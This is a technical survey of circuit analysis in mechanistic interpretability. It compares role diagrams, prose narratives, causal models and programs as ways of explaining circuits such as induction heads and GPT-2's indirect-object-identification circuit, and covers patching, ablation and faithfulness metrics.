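# Forms of algorithmic explanation in circuit analysis: role diagrams, narratives, causal models and programs

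## What a circuit is, and four ways to write down what it computes

Circuit analysis is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally. It takes one behaviour of a network at a time, such as continuing a repeated phrase or making a verb agree with its subject, and looks for the parts that produce it. Those parts and the connections between them form a circuit. Finding them is only the start of reverse engineering a network, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions.

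Researchers have automated much of the first step, but they have not agreed on what the second should produce. An analyst may draw a diagram that labels each part, write a few paragraphs of prose, set out a small causal model, or write a program. All four can describe the same circuit correctly, yet a reader may draw different predictions from them, or none, about what the circuit does on an untested input.

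### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces a prediction of the next token. It first swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers, and then updates that vector layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back in. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

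h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l, a is what the attention heads of that layer contribute, and f is what the MLP layer contributes. Because each layer adds to the stream, anything an early component writes stays available to later ones unless some component cancels it. Two components many layers apart can therefore work as a pair.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. At the current position it computes a query, and at every position up to and including that one it computes a key. The match between query and key gives a score s, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to 1:

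weight on position j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The head then mixes a value vector from each position in proportion to these weights and writes the mixture into the stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one set of matrices determines where a head reads and another determines what it writes, so a full description of a head has to cover both.

An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately, using two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them; the units in the middle are its neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Analysts usually track the difference between the logit for the right answer and the logit for a chosen wrong answer. Rai and colleagues recommend this measure because it discounts any component that raises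 both logits equally.

### Finding a circuit and scoring it

Circuit analysts treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, sometimes single neurons, and an edge joins two nodes when the second takes the first one's output as input. A circuit is a part of this graph that the analyst claims carries out one behaviour.

The standard tool for finding a circuit is activation patching, which takes three runs of the network. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the first run uses the prompt "The capital city of France is", and the analyst stores every activation. The second uses the same sentence with Italy. In the third, the analyst runs the France prompt again but replaces one component's activation with its value from the Italy run. If the prediction moves from Paris towards Rome, that component mattered. The analyst can also do the reverse, running the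 Italy prompt and restoring one component's activation from the France run. Patching into the France run tests whether the behaviour needs the component, and restoring tests how far the component alone brings the behaviour back. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that many people also say "activation patching" when they insert zeros or noise.

Inserting zeros or noise is a form of ablation, which removes a component's contribution instead of swapping in a meaningful alternative, though any replacement value has its own effect on the result.

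| Ablation | What replaces the activation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros | the network may never have met this value in training |
| Noise | the activation plus random noise | the same |
| Mean | the average over many inputs | the average can be unlike any real activation |
| Resampling | the value from another input | the result depends on which other input supplies it |

To illustrate the problem with averages, Rai and colleagues suppose that a component's activations lie on a circle. The mean activation is then the centre of the circle, a value the component never takes. Resampling avoids this problem, but the task being tested then depends on the second input. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which the network must choose between two names. If the second input replaces one name with a random one, the task becomes picking the right name over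 a random name, which is different from producing the right name.

The choice of what replaces an ablated activation can decide whether a circuit appears to work at all. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for a code-documentation task, found by swapping in activations from altered prompts. Under mean ablation, two of them scored 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in a third model scored 0.92. How much this choice matters also depends on the method. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, in the small language model GPT-2. Ranking the backups by ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. A method that ablates heads in combination scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under all four replacement rules tested.

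With a circuit in hand, the analyst ablates everything outside it and measures what remains of the behaviour. The usual score is faithfulness, which Mueller and colleagues define as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(fully ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(fully ablated))

where m is typically the logit difference. Say the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.2. Faithfulness is then 2.7 / 3.5, or about 0.77. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model on this measure.

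A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that push against the right answer. A score of 1.2 is a good result for an analyst looking for the parts that help with a task, but an analyst who wants to explain what the model does, including its mistakes, should count the extra 0.2 as error. Mueller and colleagues found that the literature uses "faithfulness" for both aims, and they proposed a separate metric for each.

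*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, and that the full network may depend on it far less because other components can compensate for its loss. For this reason, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, pair faithfulness with completeness, the same ratio measured with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model left running. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. For subject-verb agreement in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, they came close to both scores with about 200 neurons.

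### Why a list of parts is not yet an algorithm

An engineer can use a list of two hundred neurons with near-perfect scores to decide where to intervene, but the list leaves out what the neurons represent and what steps they compute.

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which any information-processing machine can be described. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies them to neural networks. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how it represents inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes from one to the other. The implementation level covers how the machine is physically built. For example, a device that adds two numbers might carry digits from column to column, or it might look up each sum in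 a stored table. The two devices do the same job by different algorithms, and you could not tell them apart from a list of the chips that matter.

Anyone with a neural network's weights knows every multiplication it performs, so the network is fully known at the implementation level. A circuit narrows this down to a subset of the network's operations. An account of what the circuit computes belongs one level higher, and recent experiments suggest that the gap between the two levels is large.

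Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models, using the attention heads and MLP layers with the highest importance scores. Zeroing a task's own circuit greatly reduced accuracy on most tasks. Zeroing another task's circuit reduced it nearly as much, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under another. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers whatever the task, so two quite different tasks can yield nearly the same list of heads and layers. Circuits of single neurons were far more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

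Circuits with different parts can also share a mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with rare tokens also worked for common ones and vice versa, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. As a control, they trained small transformers to follow one of two distinct rules depending on a cue, and the same procedure detected the difference in mechanism. Their tests could not detect specialisation at single token positions or inside a component, so it is only at the level of heads and layers that the result makes a different list of parts weak evidence of a different algorithm.

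Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where they go through the same steps. The formula above compares only outputs.

### One circuit in four forms

The induction circuit is small enough to write out in full. It continues repeated patterns by raising the probability of B after "A B … A". Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". Elhage and colleagues found it in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) stress in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the rule holds whatever A and B are, so the circuit is not just a table of common word pairs.

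The circuit uses two attention heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of B also holds information about the A before it. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, the final A, and its keys from the copied information. The query therefore matches most strongly at the position of B, one step after the earlier A, and the head reads B from there and raises B's logit. The circuit needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

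A role diagram of the circuit names each component and shows what passes between them:

```
earlier A --> previous-token head --(key at B's position)--+


|
final A ----------------------(query)----------------------+--> induction head --> logit of B


|
B ----------------------------(value)----------------------+
```

A narrative puts the same content into prose, for example: "An early head marks each token with the token before it. When A appears again, a later head finds the token marked with A and copies it as the prediction." *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the circuit in two such steps.

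For the third form, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, supply a definition. A causal model is a set of variables together with a mechanism for each, a function that computes the variable's value from the values of its parents. For an input of tokens x_1 to x_n, the induction circuit becomes:

- P_j = x_(j−1), the token before position j
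- S = the position j at which P_j = x_n
- Y = x_S, the prediction

This form commits its author to more than the prose does, because it implies that something inside the network corresponds to P and something else to S. An analyst can test this with an interchange intervention, which means setting S in the model and its counterpart in the network to the values they take on a second input, then comparing the outputs of the model and the network.

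The last form is a program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for explanations detailed enough to be "runnable", and this one runs:

```
def predict_next(tokens):
    current = tokens[-1]
    for j in range(len(tokens) - 1, 0, -1):   # latest position first
        if tokens[j - 1] == current:
            return tokens[j]
    return None                               # no earlier match
```

On any input with exactly one earlier A, all four forms lead to the same answer.

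### The same four forms on a new case

Now suppose A appears twice before the final A, followed by B the first time and C the second, as in "A B … A C … A". What should the circuit predict?

The diagram's labels fit C as well as B, and a reader could add a second set of arrows without contradicting anything in it. The narrative is also ambiguous, because "the token marked with A" assumes that there is only one such token. Wording can also unintentionally favor one reading. In one passage, Olsson and colleagues describe the head as finding the token that "came after it last time", which suggests C. In another, they say the head searches for "a previous place in the sequence" where A occurred, which could mean either place.

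The gap is at least visible in the causal model. The mechanism for S must return one position, but two qualify here, so the function is undefined for this input. The author can restrict the model to inputs with a single match, or write a new mechanism and defend it.

The program returns C because its loop starts from the end of the text. A loop from the beginning would have returned B. Both versions reproduce the network's output on every input with a single match, so success on those inputs doesn't favour one over the other. Code has to do something in every case, so the programmer may easily settle a question about the network by habit.

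A program closer to the real mechanism would replace the search with softmax attention. The RASP family of languages, whose operations correspond to a transformer's, is designed for writing such programs.

```
def attention_by_token(tokens):
    current = tokens[-1]
    scores = [8 if j > 0 and tokens[j - 1] == current else 0
              for j in range(len(tokens))]
    weights = softmax(scores)
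    return total_weight_for_each_token(tokens, weights)
```

The score of 8 stands for a strong match. Let the final A attend over 22 positions, of which two match and twenty do not. Since exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(0) is 1, each match receives

2,981 / (2 × 2,981 + 20) ≈ 0.498

and the other twenty positions share the remaining third of one percent. The head then writes an almost even mixture of B and C into the stream, and whatever else the network computes breaks the tie. A small preference in the scores would change this a good deal. If the match at C scored 9 instead of 8, C would receive about 0.73 of the attention and B about 0.27.

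The two programs can also give conflicting answers. If B follows A twice and then C follows A once, the loop returns C, while the softmax program puts about two thirds of its weight on B.

Real networks do not consistently behave like either program. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a text that mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate bridge. The text ends with someone who has seen the Alamo and realised how much they liked "San". An induction head in an early layer attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", much as the softmax program would. A head in a later layer attended more to "Antonio", which fits the context, whereas the latest-match program would have answered "Francisco".

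*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. It compares rules that all copy the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one but choose that occurrence differently. Copying from the occurrence that a group of 16 heads attended to brought more than twice the improvement of copying from the latest one. In the disputed cases that the heads got right, they had usually picked an occurrence other than the most recent. The program above is therefore wrong as an account of these heads, though it would pass a test that used only cases with one earlier occurrence.

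### Three separate demands

The case of B and C pulls apart three things that people tend to ask of an explanation all at once.

The first is prediction, meaning whether a reader can work out from the explanation alone what the network will do on an input that wasn't used to make it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. By this standard the latest-match program does better than the diagram in one respect, since it gives an answer that can turn out to be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), call this virtue precision, because a precise explanation rules out more of what might happen. An account compatible with both B and C avoids refutation here only because a reader can't use it to predict which will occur.

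Generalization requires an explanation to stay true when conditions change, such as the kind of text, the wording of the task, or the model. *Evaluating Explanations* contrasts success on the data an explanation was built to fit with success on new data, which may come from the same source or from a deliberately different one. An explanation can make very good predictions for new inputs of the familiar kind and still fail on other kinds.

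The induction account has a mixed record on this. Elhage and colleagues ran their small model on random tokens repeated three times, text unlike anything in its training, and the heads still attended where the account predicts. Results vary more across models. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that some models favour the token right after a repeated one, as the account implies, but that a Llama model's probabilities stayed fairly flat across positions. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of induction head that copies whole words or concepts rather than single tokens. When they ablated the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. The two-head account covers verbatim copying but not this second route. Olsson and colleagues had already limited their claim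 that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large ones.

An explanation is verifiable if someone other than its author can check that the network takes the steps it describes, and can say beforehand what result would count against it. Correct outputs are not enough, because the loop and the softmax program give the same output on every single-match input but describe different internal steps. To tell them apart, one has to look at the attention weights or intervene on them. Verification matters because, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes, an explanation can look plausible without reflecting the model's computation.

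Even a simple label like "previous-token head" can fail such a check. Saanum and colleagues ablated a head in Qwen2.5 that clearly attends to the previous token. The induction head in the next layer could still find the tokens that followed earlier matches, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right context. If the ablated head had only passed along the previous token, the induction head should have lost the ability to find those tokens at all.

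## Naming the roles of components and drawing the diagram

To draw a role diagram, an analyst needs to know which components pass information to which, and what they pass. Patching experiments show where to draw the arrows. To choose the labels, the analyst looks at where each head attends and what it writes, then gives the same name to heads that behave alike.

The best-known role diagram is in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the right answer, Mary, is the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

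### Working backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backward, looking at each step for heads that directly affect the parts they had already found. They introduced path patching because ordinary activation patching can't isolate a direct effect: changing one head also changes every later head that reads from it. In path patching, the analyst runs the model on a second sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, takes one head's output from that run, and lets it reach only one chosen destination. All other attention heads keep their original values. If the logit difference falls, that path carries something the model uses for the task.

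Three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out when the logits were the destination. At the final "to", these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on Mary, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. To check, the researchers passed names through the matrices that determine what each head writes. For these three heads, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name movers. They called two other heads negative name movers because these attended in the same way but lowered the logit of the name.

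The researchers next patched paths into the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affected these queries. These heads attend mainly to the second "John", and patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The researchers called them S-inhibition heads (S for subject). One step further back, they found heads that attend from the second "John" to the first, and others that attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John".

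These heads attend to "went", as induction heads would, and they behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens. In this circuit, though, later heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John", not as a prediction of the next word. The label "induction head" therefore fits their attention pattern but is misleading about what their output is for.

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

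| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about the first "John" to "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "John", find the first and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | at the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | at "to", turn the name movers away from "John" |
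| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | at "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | at "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | take over if the name movers fail |

Without the negative and backup heads, the diagram looks like this:

```
first John --> duplicate-token heads -----------------+
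    |                                                 |
    +--> previous-token heads --> induction heads ----+--> S-inhibition heads

|

(query)

v
Mary -------------------------(value)------------------------> name movers --> logit of Mary
```

Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as a three-step algorithm: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. The diagram contains no MLP layers because the researchers left them running. When they did knock out every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

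### Scoring the circuit

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. To measure faithfulness, they replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

A circuit is complete if it still matches the full model after the analyst removes the same heads from both. Removing all three name movers lowered the model's logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A circuit without those backups could look faithful and still mispredict the effect of removing name movers. When the researchers removed random sets of heads, or whole classes, the circuit and the model stayed close. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers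 could not identify what the circuit was missing.

The last criterion, minimality, requires every head to make a difference in at least one setting. All 26 did, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original score.

For comparison, the researchers also scored a smaller circuit with 13 of the 26 heads. It had no backup or negative heads, and only two induction and two duplicate-token heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so someone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen it. But removing heads at random easily showed that it was incomplete.

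### Repeating both names

If the model finds the answer by rejecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues kept the opening that introduces John and Mary, but added a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference dropped to 1.23. A control with an extra "John" instead of an extra "Mary" produced only 0.4% errors, so the added length did not cause the errors.

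This is a real but modest prediction from a circuit. The researchers remarked that the examples "could have been found without our circuit with enough effort". The three-step algorithm also doesn't account for the other 77% of cases. Once it has removed both repeated names, it has nothing left to output, yet the model usually gets the answer right. The diagram doesn't cover some other errors at all. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that GPT-2 small failed 93.3% of their prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys".

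In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on sentences of this kind. Their DoubleIO prompts repeat both names by adding a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time. The table gives the logit differences.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit / model | Circuit with added edges |
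|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.974 |

The circuit did better than the model it is supposed to explain, on sentences where its algorithm should have failed. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way analysts test circuits, and named the effect "S2 hacking", after the usual label for the second occurrence of the subject. It works as follows:

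1. In the original IOI sentences only John occurs twice. Wang and colleagues therefore found just one word, the second "John", from which the paths into the duplicate-token heads mattered. The circuit includes those paths and leaves out the corresponding paths from every other word.
2. To run the circuit alone, the analyst replaces everything outside it with averages. In a DoubleIO sentence, this wipes out the paths from the second "Mary".
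3. The duplicate-token heads now receive the information that John is a repeat, but not that Mary is one too.
4. The S-inhibition heads turn the name movers away from John, and the name movers output Mary.

Nainani and colleagues compared how much attention each head gave to the repetition that leads to the right answer and to the one that leads to the wrong answer. In the full model, duplicate-token head 3.0, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 and S-inhibition head 8.6 divided their attention about equally between the two. In the isolated circuit, all four attended more to the helpful repetition, head 8.6 by more than two to one. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attended much more to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still scores the right name higher in about 89% of DoubleIO sentences.

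The knockout procedure had thus supplied the circuit with the answer. This error is visible only in the comparison with the full model, where the ratio is far above 1. Judged by the circuit's accuracy alone, the explanation would have seemed to generalize very well.

The role labels generalized better than the arrows. When Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on DoubleIO sentences, they found the same 26 heads and needed only 10 edges beyond the original 110, all from the second "Mary". TripleIO needed another 10. With these edges, the circuit's logit difference fell to a little over three quarters of the model's. In the larger diagram, both names feed into the S-inhibition heads, and nothing in it determines which name those heads suppress. Head 2.2 seems to explain part of this. It was labeled a previous-token head, but it attended mostly to whichever name came first, and the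 model did better when that name was Mary.

### How inputs combine

An arrow into a box shows that one component affects another, but not how the box combines its inputs. A reader needs to know this when two inputs would lead to different outputs.

Wang and colleagues worked out one such rule. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals: the name to avoid, and the position to avoid. In an ordinary sentence both point to John. To set them against each other, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from a sentence in which Mary and John had swapped places in the opening clause. The name to avoid was still John, but the position was now Mary's. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred John. Across six such combinations, a weighted sum fitted well:

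logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as 1 when it is the original and −1 when it is inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. For the swapped sentence, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, not far from the measured −0.99. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. The formula lets a reader predict which signal has the stronger effect and by roughly how much, but the diagram shows this relationship only as a single arrow from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers.

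*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the rules for combining a component's inputs into three types. Suppose two heads feed a third component. In an AND gate the component needs both inputs, in an OR gate either is enough, and in an ADDER gate each contributes a share. All three look the same in a diagram that shows only connections. If the analyst removes one input, the AND gate's effect disappears, the OR gate's stays the same, and the ADDER gate's shrinks.

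The type of gate also affects which arrows an analyst finds. Most discovery methods start from a normal run and corrupt one part at a time. Corrupting one input of an OR gate changes nothing, so these methods find some of its inputs at best. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring one part at a time reveals OR gates but misses inputs to AND gates, because one restored input is not enough. Chen and colleagues run both procedures and compare the results. An arrow that appears only under corruption belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only under restoration belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears under both belongs to an ADDER. They found that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths for different functions that the task needs. Adding gate types to a diagram would remove much of the ambiguity, but the label "ADDER" would still not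 show how much each input contributes, such as that position counts for more than twice as much as name.

### Attribution graphs

A whole attention head or MLP layer can do many unrelated jobs, so a single label rarely covers it. One response is to draw the diagram with smaller parts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the MLP outputs. The transcoder has up to 30 million units, called features, and typically at most a few hundred are active on any one token. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or the start of an acronym.

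The substitution is imperfect. In an 18-layer model, the version with transcoder features predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part back in as "error nodes" and hold all attention weights at the values from the original run. Within this corrected copy, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

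edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. Unlike the IOI diagram, the attribution graph therefore has an explicit rule at every feature, but these rules apply only to the one prompt.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The analyst then labels the remaining features, mostly by hand, and merges similar ones into "supernodes". For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to "digital" in different contexts. The researchers merged them because only the initial D matters here. The differences between them might matter on another prompt, so the supernode and its label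 apply only to this one.

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues reverse the activity of one supernode in the original model and check whether the other supernodes change as the edges imply. They mostly did. Across many pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. The match is good one layer after an intervention but gets much worse over many layers.

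The largest gap in attribution graphs concerns attention, because the method takes attention weights as given. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" by induction. The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why any head attended to it. For this behaviour, the old two-head diagram explains more than a graph with thousands of features. The graphs also omit features that matter because they are inactive, such as one that another feature has suppressed. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) described the graphs as a way to "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

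Labels remain a weak point at this scale too. Ameisen and colleagues first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but on closer inspection found that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates both labelling and grouping, but its grouping ignores a feature's position in the network and its connections, which human analysts consider. Researchers also disagree about whether learned features are the right components to use. Ameisen and colleagues found them clearly better than the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how much of a graph's influence on the output traces back to the prompt instead of to error nodes. At practical sizes, one family of transcoders beat plain neurons on this measure and another did not.

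### Networks that yield small diagrams

Another approach is to train a network whose own parts are easier to label. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer model of children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit until it scored well on two ratios:

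F = P(circuit alone) / P(full model)

C = P(circuit removed) / P(full model)

P is the probability of "eat". F is faithfulness and C is completeness, measured much as Arora and colleagues measure them, so a perfect circuit again has F = 1 and C = 0. A circuit of 11 neurons reached F = 0.95 and C = 0.2. These neurons alone give "eat" a probability of roughly 0.94, and without them the probability falls to roughly 0.2. Removing 11 random neurons has almost no effect.

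The diagram is easy to read. Early neurons respond to "for", "something" and "to", others respond to a named character and to hunger, and late ones promote verbs in general or "eat" in particular. When Korznikov and colleagues set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached F = 0.95, but some of these circuits are far from complete. For a sentence ending in "mirror", three neurons gave F = 0.96 but C = 0.91, so the model does almost as well without them. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, with attention running as normal, and each one covers a single prompt.

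*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* makes the connections between components sparse by forcing most weights to zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. The circuit that closes a string in Python code with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw with every weight. One early neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to choose the matching closing quote. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one by one, which was not true of dense models. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of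 similar ability.

The circuit that decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two shows most clearly what an explicit rule adds. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as a list gets longer, so the model can make errors that a reader would not expect from a diagram labelled "bracket counter". Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and stray open brackets in an earlier comment should make it mistake a flat list for a nested one. The researchers tested both predictions, and the model made the expected mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

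## Writing the account in plain language, by hand or with a language model

Prose can explain how a component does its job, which a short label such as "bracket counter" leaves out. But prose can also be too vague to make a specific claim. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Insights* that language models asked to describe a component from its activations alone often produce phrases like "variety of words on variety of topics".

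### From measurements to a sentence

An analyst usually records when a component is active and where it attends, forms a hypothesis about what it computes, and intervenes on it to test the hypothesis. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built HyVE, an agent that follows this routine. An agent here is a language model that can run code and choose its next step.

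In one HyVE example, a two-layer transformer reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c x a" the right outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HyVE first compared the first MLP layer's outputs for different letters. The vectors for "x" were about 2.65 away from those for other letters, which were all within 0.07 of each other. This led to the hypothesis that the layer marks each position as "x" or "not x". To test it, HyVE replaced the layer's output at an "x" with its output for another letter. The model's answer changed almost as if the letter itself had changed, with a normalised effect of 0.97, and 0.99 for the reverse swap. The resulting sentence correctly described the layer as detecting whether each letter is "x" and writing a yes-or-no signal.

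HyVE described the attention head in the second layer less accurately. According to its description, the head reads these signals, attends "preferentially to 'x' positions", and produces the running fraction. The head actually attends equally to every position so far, and the fraction is the average of the signals. The claim about attention also doesn't fit the claim about the fraction, because in "c x a" a head that attended only to "x" would output 1 at the end instead of 1/3. HyVE's test could not detect the mistake because it replaced the head's output with an average value, which shows only whether the head is needed for the task.

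The prompt that Khan and colleagues wrote for HyVE asks for what the component computes, which positions or tokens it works on, and what it contributes downstream. It also asks for a claim that could turn out false, and the surest way to get one is to write down the result that would refute it. Their own reference note for the head is vague by this standard: "Aggregates prefix fraction by attending over previous positions." A testable version would be:

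> On any string of letters from this task, the head at position t attends equally to positions 1 to t and averages the x-or-not signals that the first MLP layer wrote there. The model outputs this average as the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The account is wrong if "x" positions receive more attention than others, or if switching one signal from "not x" to "x" does not raise the output at t by about 1/t.

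For "c x a", switching the signal at "a" should change the last output from 1/3 to 2/3. A head that attended only to "x" positions would output 1 both before and after the switch. The original note fits both heads.

### Exceptions, purposes and doubts

Some of what an analyst learns is hard to express except in plain language. Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers, A + B + C. One head in layer 16 attends mostly to C, so HyVE first hypothesized that it was a main carrier of C to the final position. HyVE rejected this hypothesis because removing the head did not lower accuracy. It then hypothesized that the head is a backup, and removing the head together with two heads in layer 15 did lower accuracy further. It would be hard to draw a diagram showing that this head carries C but matters only when two earlier heads are missing.

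Prose can also state a purpose and mark it as a guess. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit lower the logit of the right answer, and one hypothesis is that they protect the model against overconfident errors. A diagram can show the negative effect, but it has no obvious way to show the suspected reason or the analyst's uncertainty.

### Comparing an agent's text with the experts' text

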